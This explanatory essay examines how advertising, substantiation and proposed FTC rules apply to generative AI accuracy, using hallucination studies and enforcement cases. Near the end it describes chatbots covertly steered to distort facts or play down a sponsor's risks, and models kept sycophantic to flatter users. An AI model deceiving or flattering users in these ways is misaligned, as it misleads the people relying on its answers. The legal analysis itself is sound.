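# What legal accuracy requirements could mean for generative AI systems

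## How generative systems get things wrong, and two meanings of accuracy

A generative AI system produces new text, images or other content in reply to a prompt. The most familiar examples are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, which use language models to write answers to questions on almost any subject. Some of these answers are false. Legal accuracy requirements make a company answerable, to a regulator or to the person harmed, when it supplies wrong information or cannot support its claims. Nearly all of these requirements are older than generative AI, and legislators and judges made them with advertisers, device makers, credit bureaus and newspapers in mind.

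"Accuracy" has no single definition across these rules. Advertising law allows a company to make an objective claim about its product only if it already has adequate evidence for it. Medical device regulators look at how well a product performs for the specific use its maker states. A US credit bureau must follow reasonable procedures to make its reports about people accurate, and must correct its mistakes. Defamation law holds a speaker liable for a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation, usually only if the speaker was at fault. All these rules are hard to apply to a chatbot because nobody fixes the subject, form or length of its answers in advance.

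### From next-word prediction to a false sentence

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a marker that ends the answer. The probabilities come from training, in which the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts billions of internal numbers to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. Later rounds of training push the model toward answers that human raters or automatic checks score well.

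Nothing in the basic loop checks the finished sentence against the world. Training text contains many true sentences, so a likely continuation is often true, and it is very reliable for facts that thousands of pages repeat. For a fact that appeared on one page or none, the model still computes probabilities, and the loop still produces a date or name of the right type. Suppose someone asks for the filing deadline at a small county court. The model might give "30 days" a probability of 50% and "21 days" a probability of 30% because many other courts use those periods. Either answer would read as fluently as a well-documented fact, such as the boiling point of water.

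Plausible outputs that are false or that their sources do not support are usually called hallucinations. In its *Generative AI third call for evidence* of April 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, attributed hallucinations to the "probabilistic nature" of the models. Common training and scoring methods make hallucinations more likely by rewarding guesses over answers such as "I don't know".

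The random choice of tokens also means that a system can answer the same question correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next. Google DeepMind released a test of this, Humanity's First Exam, on November 24, 2026. The questions are easy, such as school arithmetic and simple logic, but a model earns credit only if it answers correctly on every one of many attempts. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, did this on just over 92% of the question families. When one correct attempt was enough, the top twelve models all scored between 99.3% and 100%. Repetition alone explains part of such a gap, since a system with a 99% chance of being right on each independent try has a 0.99¹⁰ chance, or about 90%, of being right ten times in a row.

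### What retrieval mends and what it adds

Many chatbots now search the web or a collection of documents before answering. The system adds the passages it finds to the prompt, and the model generates its answer from them, usually with links. This technique, called retrieval, helps most with recent and obscure facts, because the right date or name is now in the prompt.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured how much web search helps. The researchers prepared 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. They had a second model play the user and ask follow-ups, and told the model under test to cite a source for its factual claims. They judged each coding response as a whole. In the other areas, an automatic judge split the answers into single claims and checked the cited sources, in full text where needed. It marked a claim as hallucinated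 if the source did not exist or did not support what the claim attributed to it. Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate was about 60% without web search and about 30% with it. These are rough figures for a hard test, because the material was difficult and often obscure, and the judge agreed with human annotators on the content of sources only 87.9% of the time (two humans agreed with each other 92.5% of the time). Opus 4.5 is also several versions old, and hallucination rates have probably fallen since.

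The errors that remain after retrieval are harder to spot. In one example from *HalluHard*, a claim correctly cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but describes the questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires answers that do not change over time. A reader who clicks the link and sees the right title may well check no further.

A system that uses retrieval can also merge two sources wrongly. For example, an accountant might share a name and a home town with someone convicted of fraud. If a search on the name returns a page about each of them, the model may combine the pages into one fluent biography. That biography would be false because it treats two people as one, even though every detail in it has a genuine source.

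Retrieval can work as its designers intended and still produce a false answer if the source itself is false. In October 2026 a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had fabricated survey data, after several poll aggregators had picked up its numbers. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which was monitoring how seven AI products answered voters, found the firm's polls in chatbots' answers about 15 races in that autumn's US midterm elections (*FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS*, 2026).

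An answer can be right and still lack support. In early 2026, the start-up Oumi tested AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of Google's search results, for the *New York Times* by running 4,326 searches with SimpleQA questions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the summaries were correct 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3, while the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Google said the study had "serious holes", and the criticism has some merit. Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's own questions or answers are faulty, which could account for a fair part of the 9% of summaries marked wrong with Gemini 3. The sourcing result does not depend on SimpleQA's answer key in the same way. It matters legally because some rules depend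 on whether a statement is true and others on whether the company had grounds for it, so a chatbot's answer can be true and still fail a rule of the second kind.

### One statement or a million

Statement accuracy is whether a particular statement is true, or true enough for the relevant legal test. System accuracy is the share of a system's outputs that are correct on a defined set of cases. People use "accurate" for both, and a system can do very well on one and very badly on the other.

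If a system makes a million statements and 99% are true, 10,000 are false. An engineer can fairly call the system 99% accurate, but if one of the false statements describes a schoolteacher as a convicted thief, the 990,000 true ones don't help the teacher. The percentage also depends on whether we count statements or answers. If errors are independent and each answer contains 20 statements, about 82% of answers (0.99²⁰) will contain no errors.

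beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?* quotes a *New York Times* calculation that multiplied the error rate in the Oumi figures, about one in ten, by Google's more than five trillion searches a year to get tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. That total is probably too high, because the calculation assumes that every search produces an Overview and is as hard as a SimpleQA question. Even a hundredth of it would be several hundred thousand wrong answers an hour.

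A single statement can be hard to judge because its truth can depend on who is asking. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked the answers by hand. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports a recurring fault in which several models presented a rule from one part of the UK as though it applied in all four nations. Such a statement is correct only for readers where the rule applies.

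The ICO uses different terms for the two meanings. It reserves "accuracy" for the principle in UK data protection law that personal data must be correct and, where necessary, up to date. It uses "statistical accuracy" for system accuracy, which is measured by comparing a system's outputs with correctly labelled test data. The legal principle is narrower than statement accuracy because it covers only information about people.

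In the ICO's account, a system's purpose connects the two meanings of accuracy. A tool that suggests story lines to game designers may invent facts, even about real people. A tool that summarises customer complaints needs both kinds of accuracy, because the summary has to reflect the documents and the details about the customer have to be right. The ICO does not read the legal principle as requiring 100% statistical accuracy, but it expects a higher level from systems that help make decisions about people. This approach works well for a complaints tool, but it is less clear what it requires of a general chatbot, which one person uses for story lines and another for medical questions.

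### Developer, deployer, user, data subject

A false answer can involve up to four parties. The developer trains the model and makes it available. The deployer uses the model in its own product or service, as a bank does when it adds a chatbot to its website. The user types the question and reads the answer. The data subject is the person the answer describes, who is often not the user and may never learn that the answer exists. One company can be both developer and deployer. Google, for example, develops Gemini and uses it in its own search engine.

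Whether the developer or the deployer should answer for an error is already in dispute. The ICO's *Accuracy of training data and model outputs*, a summary of responses to its 2024 consultation, records that generative AI developers placed the main responsibility on deployers and users, arguing that only deployers and users decide what the model is for. A respondent from the financial sector agreed that developers cannot foresee every use but still held them primarily accountable for output quality. Both positions have some force, since a developer cannot know that a particular bank will let its chatbot quote interest rates, and the bank cannot retrain the model.

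### Error rates in 2026

Any published error rate depends on what the testers asked and how they marked the answers. Voting questions are a good example because several groups tested generative systems on them in the same year.

Just before the November 2026 midterms, McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR on a test of seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity and two of Google's AI search features. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) explain in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the researchers took common questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and asked them about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics stated a fact that was wrong or out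 of date, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

About a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Anthropic objected that part of the test used its interface for programmers, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had compared the two routes and found similar answers, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story.

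Results were much better a few months earlier in States United's *AI and Elections*, which describes two rounds of voter questions to Google's AI and ChatGPT. The error rates fell from 6.9% and 8.2% in late 2025 to zero for both in early 2026. The two studies used different questions, products and dates, so they do not contradict each other, but a company could truthfully advertise one result while a plaintiff truthfully cited the other.

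Error rates also depend on how answers are marked. Across all the questions in the midterms test, Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers, and a clear factual error or misleading claim in 10.9%. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), which tested six models on similar questions, asked whether answers were clear, complete and up to date, so a true answer can fail if it leaves out a step. Refusals also affect error rates. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) covers an error specific to coding, in which a model recommends a software package that does not exist. Among five models, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package named (5.02%) and the lowest rate per answer (2.15%), largely because it refused almost a third of the prompts.

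The phrase "hallucination rate" can mislead. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 had a rate of 86% on AA-Omniscience, a widely cited benchmark of factual questions. As arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) explains, this is the share of the questions it did not answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know. Voss's *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (2026) reports that this unreleased Google model had reached 4.2% on an updated version of the benchmark by November. If two models each answered half the questions correctly, the one with a rate of 86% would give false answers to 43% of all the questions, and the one with a rate of 4.2% to about 2%.

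## Product claims, where accuracy means evidence held in advance

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices claims that companies make about their products, such as an advertised low hallucination rate. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under it, a company's description of its product must not mislead buyers, and the company must already have good evidence for the description when it publishes it. Section 5 sets no maximum error rate for products. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws.

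### The deception test

In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) set out three elements that every deception case must contain:

1. A representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers.
2. It would mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do about the product.

The first element is easy to establish for an express claim such as "98% accurate", because the meaning is clear from the words. For an implied claim, the FTC looks at the advertisement as a whole and may need a survey or expert testimony to establish what people took from it. A company can also mislead by leaving out a fact that buyers need to understand what it did say. The FTC does not have to show that the claim actually deceived anyone.

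Under the second element, a company is not responsible for every foolish reading of its advertising. A few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but an American baker can still sell it under that name. But if an advertisement has several reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one, even if only a significant minority of buyers would read it that way. If the seller targets a particular group, such as doctors, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim.

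Accuracy rates often have more than one reasonable meaning. Suppose a company calls its chatbot "95% accurate" because 95% of the individual statements in its test answers were true. Many buyers would assume that 95% of the answers contained no errors. If each answer had 20 statements and errors were independent, only about 36% of answers would be error-free (0.95²⁰). The company would need evidence for the buyers' reading as well as its own.

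The materiality of an advertised accuracy rate is rarely in doubt. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, reasoning that a business would not pay to advertise something its customers did not care about. It also treats claims about health, safety, efficacy and performance as likely to be material. A company can offer evidence to rebut the presumption.

The FTC generally does not pursue puffery, meaning obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. Calling a chatbot "brilliant" is probably puffery, but context can change that. The FTC rejected a puffery defence from a seller that called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the phrase added credibility to grossly exaggerated claims about the antenna's performance.

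Under the 1983 statement, the FTC also looks closely before bringing a case over a product that is cheap, frequently bought and easy to evaluate, because a seller who disappoints such customers will lose them. Chatbots are cheap and people use them daily, but someone who asks a question because they do not know the answer will have trouble noticing a false one, so the risk of losing customers is a weak check on claims about factual accuracy.

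### A reasonable basis before the claim

Under the substantiation doctrine, the FTC can win a case without proving that a claim is false. In a 1972 decision involving the drug company Pfizer, it warned that advertising a product without a "reasonable basis" breaks the law "[w]hether or not the claim [was] true" (quoted in *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*).

The FTC's reasoning, given in a later policy statement (FTC, 1984), is that an objective claim about a product implies that the advertiser has grounds for it, and that consumers would rely on the claim less if they knew there were none. A company that advertises a guess about its chatbot's accuracy has therefore misled buyers about its grounds for the claim, even if the guess is right.

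The amount of evidence a company needs depends first on its advertisement. A company that writes "tests prove" or "studies show" must have at least the support it describes, and if the wording implies a certain kind of support, the company must have that kind. If the advertisement neither states nor implies any particular support, the FTC weighs the six Pfizer factors: the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of developing the evidence, and the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable.

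The factors can conflict. Suppose a company claims that "fewer than 1% of our chatbot's medical answers contain a dangerous error". The claim is specific and numerical, it concerns health, and a user who believes it may skip a visit to a doctor, all of which support requiring strong evidence. But paying doctors to mark thousands of answers is expensive, which supports requiring less. Expert practice is the least settled factor. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standards for evidence behind AI performance claims were still developing, and that it expected them to require information about both testing and training.

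A company that advertises 95% accuracy in January without having tested anything breaks the law then, even if a test in June finds 96%. Because of the June result, the FTC may still decide that a case is no longer worth bringing, or impose a narrower order. Later evidence can also show that a gap in an earlier test made no practical difference, but it cannot replace a test that the company never ran.

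FTC orders often require companies to have "competent and reliable" evidence for their claims. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 2025 against Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text, defines this as tests, analyses, research, studies or other evidence based on professional expertise. Qualified people must have conducted and evaluated the work objectively, using methods generally accepted in their profession as accurate and reliable. If professionals in the field would expect scientific evidence, the company must have it. The evidence must also be sufficient in quality, quantity and timeliness "in light of the entire body of relevant and reliable evidence", so one favorable benchmark is not enough if better tests contradict it.

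Workado must have this evidence when it first makes a claim and each time it repeats the claim. The order binds only Workado, but the same condition would be demanding for a chatbot developer that replaces its model every few months, because a score for an earlier model may be no evidence about the one customers are using now.

### Workado and the 98% claim

Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sold its AI Content Detector for $49 a month to marketers, students and other writers who wanted to know whether text would look machine-written. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company advertised that the tool could tell human from AI text "with 98.3% accuracy", including text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and that its training material included blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

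Workado's tool used a model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis and released for anyone to use. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and had used no blog posts, Wikipedia entries or text from the other AI systems that Workado named. Workado took its 98.3% figure from the students' published results on academic text and ran no tests of its own on the marketing copy that its customers submitted. On a mixture of human and AI text that was not academic, the model's best overall accuracy was 74.5%, and it identified only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

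The second figure became better known. When the FTC announced the proposed settlement in April 2025, it gave the accuracy rate on "general-purpose content" as 53%, and an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". That description is too harsh, because the 53.2% covers only AI-written texts and a coin toss would also wrongly flag half of the human-written ones. If the two published figures came from the same test, with equal numbers of each kind of text, the model correctly identified about 96% of the human-written texts. A student who wrote their own essay would then have faced roughly a 4% risk of being wrongly flagged, instead of 50%. Even so, 74.5% is far below 98.3%, and Workado had no evidence that its tool did better.

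Workado's accuracy figure came from a real test, but on the wrong kind of text. Testing more academic abstracts would not have shown how well the product worked on marketing copy. Chatbot developers face a harder version of this problem, because they often quote benchmarks of short questions with one correct answer, while customers ask for long answers on any subject.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the final order, it may claim that an AI-detection product is effective only if competent and reliable evidence supports the claim and the claim is not misleading. It must keep its test data and protocols, records of how it prevented overlap between training and test data, and its reasons for considering the test data appropriate "given the expected use cases". It also had to email its subscribers about the settlement. The order lasts at least 20 years. It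 required no payment, but each later violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088.

The final order does not require the company to show its evidence to buyers, although the FTC's earlier *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) described a duty to post a statement of the evidence on the company's website within a day of making a claim. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing. The FTC declined, reasoning that it was enough to ban unsupported claims and require the company to keep records.

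### Robot lawyers and other claims without a percentage

An accuracy claim need not contain a number. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to an AI chatbot that it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot drafted documents and gave advice as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired or retained attorneys to check the quality and accuracy of its law-related features. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The commissioners approved the final order in January 2025. It bars the company from advertising, without sufficient evidence, that its service performs like a real lawyer. ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reports that the company neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

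The DoNotPay case is more relevant than the Workado case to systems with open-ended output. Workado's detector gives one of two answers, so a tester can count the correct ones. A chatbot that offers legal advice can be wrong in many ways, such as omitting a deadline the user did not know to ask about. DoNotPay could have given the same realistic problems to its chatbot and to practising lawyers, then asked other lawyers to mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. That would be expensive, but a company that cannot afford it can stop comparing its product with a lawyer.

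The FTC has continued to bring cases over AI products in 2026, mostly about whether a product does what its seller promised at all. In August the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over a marketing service that supposedly targeted advertisements using conversations picked up by smart devices. The agency alleged that the service did not listen to anyone and consisted of resold email lists. Growth Cave had promised that its AI software would "automate nearly 100%" of setting up and running an online course, but the FTC's complaint, as described by DLA Piper (2026), alleged that users had to upload advertisements, set appointments and enter messages by hand. In March the agency settled with Air AI over claims about earnings, refunds and the performance of its products. None of these cases required the FTC to decide how often a generative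 system's answers were wrong.

The FTC has also limited how far it will go. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes its reversal in a case against Rytr, which sold a generative writing service. The FTC had alleged, among other things, that Rytr's tool could produce large numbers of consumer reviews without regard for accuracy, and Rytr accepted an order that barred it from offering review-writing services. In December 2025 the FTC set the order aside, concluding that the complaint had not described a violation of Section 5. Rytr had not itself created deceptive marketing, and the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew or should have known that its users would.

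Substantiation law therefore sets no minimum accuracy. A company can sell a chatbot that gets 40% of its answers wrong if it does not lead buyers to expect better. But under the 1983 statement, selling a product implies a promise that it is fit for the purposes for which it is sold. That promise is clear for a tool that summarises patients' records but much vaguer for a general chatbot, since a developer could argue that a system with many errors is still fit for brainstorming. The FTC's 2026 proposal on output accuracy addresses what users may expect when a company makes no numerical claim.

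### How many checks support "fewer than 1 in 100,000"?

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records for doctors and nurses. At least four major Texas hospitals used its products. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with the company over its accuracy claims. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports the two main claims, which were a rate under 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and under 1 in 100,000, the same figure, for "severe" ones. The attorney general's office alleged that these figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals.

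The company's earlier figures were looser. In an August 2023 press release, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that its software had written more than a million summaries with a hallucination rate of "<.001", and elsewhere put the rate of severe hallucinations at "less than 0.1%". The figure .001 means 1 in 1,000 without a percent sign and 1 in 100,000 with one. The stricter claim needs far more evidence, although a hundredfold improvement in a year is possible and the chief executive said in 2023 that the error rate was "improving rapidly".

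Simple probability shows how much. Let *p* be the true rate of severe errors and suppose that reviewers check *n* summaries chosen independently. The chance that they find no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below some limit, we look for the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

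A review of 3,000 summaries that finds no errors therefore supports a claim of "fewer than 1 in 1,000". A claim of "fewer than 1 in 100,000" requires reviewing about 300,000 summaries and finding no errors. A single error raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of summaries reviewed, so the company needs to review more summaries to support the same claim.

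| Advertised rate of severe errors | Reviews needed if none has an error | Reviews needed if one has an error |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| Fewer than 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 470,000 |
| Fewer than 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

The last row covers the target that Pieces was "on track" to reach, according to its chief executive in 2023. The 95% confidence level is a scientific convention, not a requirement of advertising law, but a company that chose a much lower level would have to explain why experts should accept it.

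By the time of the settlement, Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, enough for such a test. At the advertised rate, they would have contained fewer than about 54 severe hallucinations. The main difficulty is the time needed to review them. If a clinician needed five minutes to compare one summary with the patient's record, 300,000 reviews would take 25,000 hours. If reviewers noticed only 80% of severe errors, the test would need 375,000 reviews that found no severe errors. Counting how often doctors correct the drafts in ordinary use would take much less work but provide much weaker evidence, because a busy doctor can miss a false sentence.

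The calculation also assumes that the summaries are independent and resemble those that customers will receive. The first million summaries covered about 72,000 patients, or roughly 14 per patient. One mistake about a patient's allergy might recur in all 14, so checking many summaries of the same patient provides less information than checking the same number from different patients. A sample from internal medicine wards would be poor evidence of accuracy at a children's hospital.

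Finally, someone has to define "severe" before counting severe hallucinations. An invented drug dose clearly qualifies, but an invented date of admission might not. A missing allergy could be more dangerous than either, but many people would call it an omission and leave it out of a hallucination rate. In May 2026, *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) still described structured methods for assessing the patient safety risks of such summaries as limited. Pieces similarly said in its defence that it had been working on a risk classification for hallucinations because the industry had none.

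The settlement dealt mainly with these definitions. According to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*, Pieces must clearly disclose in its advertising what its accuracy metrics mean and how it calculates them. It may not make false, misleading or unsubstantiated claims about its products, and it must tell current and future customers in writing about harmful uses or misuses that it knows of or reasonably could know of. A breach would be prima facie evidence that the company violated Texas consumer protection law, enough to prove the violation unless the company rebutted it.

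Pieces paid no penalty and denied wrongdoing. It said it had represented its hallucination rate accurately and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. The settlement therefore left the true rate unresolved. For a company in this position, the safest course is to advertise a weaker number. A small firm can review 3,000 outputs, and if it finds no severe errors, it can support a claim of "fewer than 1 severe error in 1,000," which may still be a selling point.

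### "Hallucination-free" legal research

No number of clean reviews can establish a rate of zero, because 3/*n* is always above zero. Yet companies selling legal research tools came close to claiming zero in 2023 and 2024. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext said its product CoCounsel "does not make up facts". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

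In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) compared three of these products with OpenAI's GPT-4. They wrote more than 200 legal questions, registered them before the test so that they could not later pick the most damaging ones, and reviewed the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. Refusals and answers without proper citations counted as incomplete.

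The three products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65% accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two products. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. The researchers designed the questions to expose weaknesses, so the hallucination rates were probably higher than lawyers would have seen in everyday work. But with about 200 questions, the margin of error on a 17% rate is only about five percentage points, so even the lowest rate was well above "nearly zero".

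These figures are out of date because the models of early 2024 were much weaker than today's. The 2026 *HalluHard* test also included legal cases, but its rates are per claim rather than per answer and come from general models, so they cannot show whether the legal products have improved.

Whether the LexisNexis slogan was deceptive depends on how readers understood it. Read literally, it means only that the linked citations are real. Software can ensure this by checking every citation against a database before showing it, and a company could support the claim by documenting that check, without estimating from a sample how often the citations are real. But an answer can cite a real case and still get the law wrong. In response to one of the researchers' trial questions, for example, Lexis+ AI relied on the "undue burden" standard from *Casey*, an abortion case that the Supreme Court had overruled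 in 2022.

The FTC would judge the slogan by how lawyers, a sophisticated audience, understand it. Some would notice the word "citations" and read it narrowly, but others would reasonably take "hallucination-free" to mean that the tool does not misstate the law, particularly since the vendors' marketing often left the term undefined. If a significant minority read it that way, the company would need evidence for the broader claim too.

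### When small print cures a headline

Companies often try to narrow a bold claim with a qualification elsewhere. In the 1983 statement, the FTC said that accurate text may not remedy a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. A disclosure has to be legible and understandable, and consumers have to be likely to notice it. Such a disclosure may still come too late, because a seller who first attracts a buyer with a deceptive claim may have broken the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying.

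The FTC's older cases show that the importance of a qualification matters as much as the size of its print. Litton advertised surveys of independent service technicians and disclosed in small print that the surveys covered only agencies "authorized" by Litton. The disclosure did not save the advertisement, because it undercut the headline's description of who had taken part. In the same case, the FTC accepted small print explaining that the technicians serviced Litton and one other brand, a detail of limited relevance. In a case about a contest, the text corrected a possibly misleading headline because nobody could enter without reading it.

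Many chatbots carry a standing notice that they can make mistakes, but this does little to protect a company that advertises a specific accuracy rate. The notice is true of a product that is 98% accurate and of one that is 53% accurate, so it does not correct a claim of 98% when the true rate is 53%. The FTC reached a similar result in the Listerine case, where the maker of the mouthwash had stated that it offered no absolute prevention and then promised fewer colds. Users also see a notice under the chat box only after the advertisement has persuaded them. DiResta reports that the FTC's 2026 proposal also rejects disclosures buried in terms of service.

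A standing notice is more useful to a company that has made no strong claim, because it helps keep users' general expectations realistic. Its effect on a defamation claim by someone the chatbot describes is a separate matter.

A qualification could have helped Workado if the company had placed it beside the 98.3% figure, in similar type, and stated that the figure applied to academic text and that the best result on other text was 74.5%. Few marketers would then have bought the tool because of the 98.3% figure, which suggests that the limitation was material.

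A guarantee does not excuse a false claim either. In a 2023 release, Pieces advertised that it contractually guaranteed its low hallucination rate. The FTC has long held that offering a refund is no defence to deceptive advertising, although it can treat a guarantee that the company honours as a reason not to bring a case. In a case against Sears, the agency reasoned that a refund does not compensate buyers for the time and expense of returning a large purchase. A hospital's uncompensated loss could be much greater, because a refund cannot reverse a treatment that a doctor chose based on a false summary.

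## Rules that demand truthful answers

Substantiation law covers what a company claims about its chatbot, but some newer rules cover the chatbot's answers. The FTC has proposed one that would do this indirectly, by treating the sale of a chatbot as a promise about how its maker designed it. US procurement rules and Chinese regulations set more direct duties, and three Oxford researchers have argued that European law should contain a general duty.

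### The FTC's argument, step by step

In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which calls for a "minimally burdensome" national AI policy and directs several agencies to challenge state AI laws. It gave the FTC 90 days to explain when the FTC Act's ban on deception overrides state laws that make companies alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. On July 1, almost four months after the deadline, the agency published a draft called *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and it took comments until July 31. The statement was still a proposal at the end of August, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version since.

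According to *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the FTC believes AI companies have told the public, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems aim to do what users ask, faithfully and accurately, within technical and financial limits. The agency therefore considers it reasonable for consumers to expect truthful answers, undistorted by hidden ideological goals.

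The FTC concludes from this that a company probably deceives users if it steers its system toward a goal that they did not request and would not expect. Its main example is a hypothetical developer that secretly trains a model to distort answers to factual questions to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices". Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) reports that the FTC also regards companies' claims about faithful and accurate output as material, as the deception test requires, unless the claims carry adequate disclaimers.

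A company can avoid liability by clearly telling users that it is putting another goal ahead of what they asked for or would expect. A sentence in the terms of service, or a single notice that later marketing contradicts, may not be enough. The more surprising the goal, the more prominent and persistent the notice has to be.

The FTC also says that a company that steers its system to comply with a state law can still be deceiving its users, and that the FTC Act overrides a state law that requires deception. When it announced the proposal, the FTC (2026) gave the example of Colorado's AI Act, which it said "appears to coerce" companies into altering their models' output to advance the state's ideological objectives.

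Most of this argument depends on the claim about consumer expectations, for which the FTC offers little evidence, as three advocacy groups point out in a joint filing, *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The FTC cites no survey, study or complaint data, although it reminds companies in the same document that they must substantiate their own claims. It does quote marketing, but the companies promise different things. xAI advertises its chatbot Grok as "truth-seeking" and offers "unfiltered answers", while Anthropic describes Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". Someone who asks about lethal drug doses should expect the two chatbots to respond differently.

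The FTC has also rejected a similar argument. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026), by former FTC adviser Kevin Moriarty, recounts the *International Harvester* case, in which the agency's staff argued that offering a product implies a basic level of safety, so silence about a danger is deceptive. The commissioners refused to go that far because doing so would expand the concept of deception "virtually without limits". A case against a company that advertised a "truth-seeking" chatbot and secretly instructed it to slant its answers would therefore be much stronger than one against a company that simply put a chatbot on sale.

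### Deliberate steering and ordinary mistakes

The proposal largely does not cover ordinary errors. According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC accepts that hallucinations caused by technical limits do not in themselves violate Section 5, but a company can still break the law by misrepresenting how often they occur.

Suppose two chatbots wrongly tell a user that a certain painkiller is safe to take with alcohol. One had little information and produced a plausible answer. The other had instructions from its maker to play down the risks of a sponsor's products. The user faces the same danger from both, but only the second chatbot falls within the FTC's theory. Because the answers look identical, the agency would usually need the training instructions, internal messages or system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model before the user's first message) to prove the difference.

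Some training choices are hard to classify. For example, a developer might deliberately keep a scoring method that rewards guessing. This method produces more false answers, but the developer does not want any particular answer to be false. The FTC would probably treat the false answers as hallucinations.

Flattery is closer to steering. The Cato Institute's *Public Comment* describes OpenAI's choice to make a model less sycophantic, or less eager to please, as a subjective editorial decision. If a company instead kept the flattering version because it brought users back more often, someone who asked for an honest opinion of a business plan would receive praise shaped by an undisclosed commercial goal. The FTC writes mostly about ideology, but its reasoning covers this case too. Moriarty similarly notes that users might reasonably expect product recommendations to serve their interests rather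 than an advertiser's.

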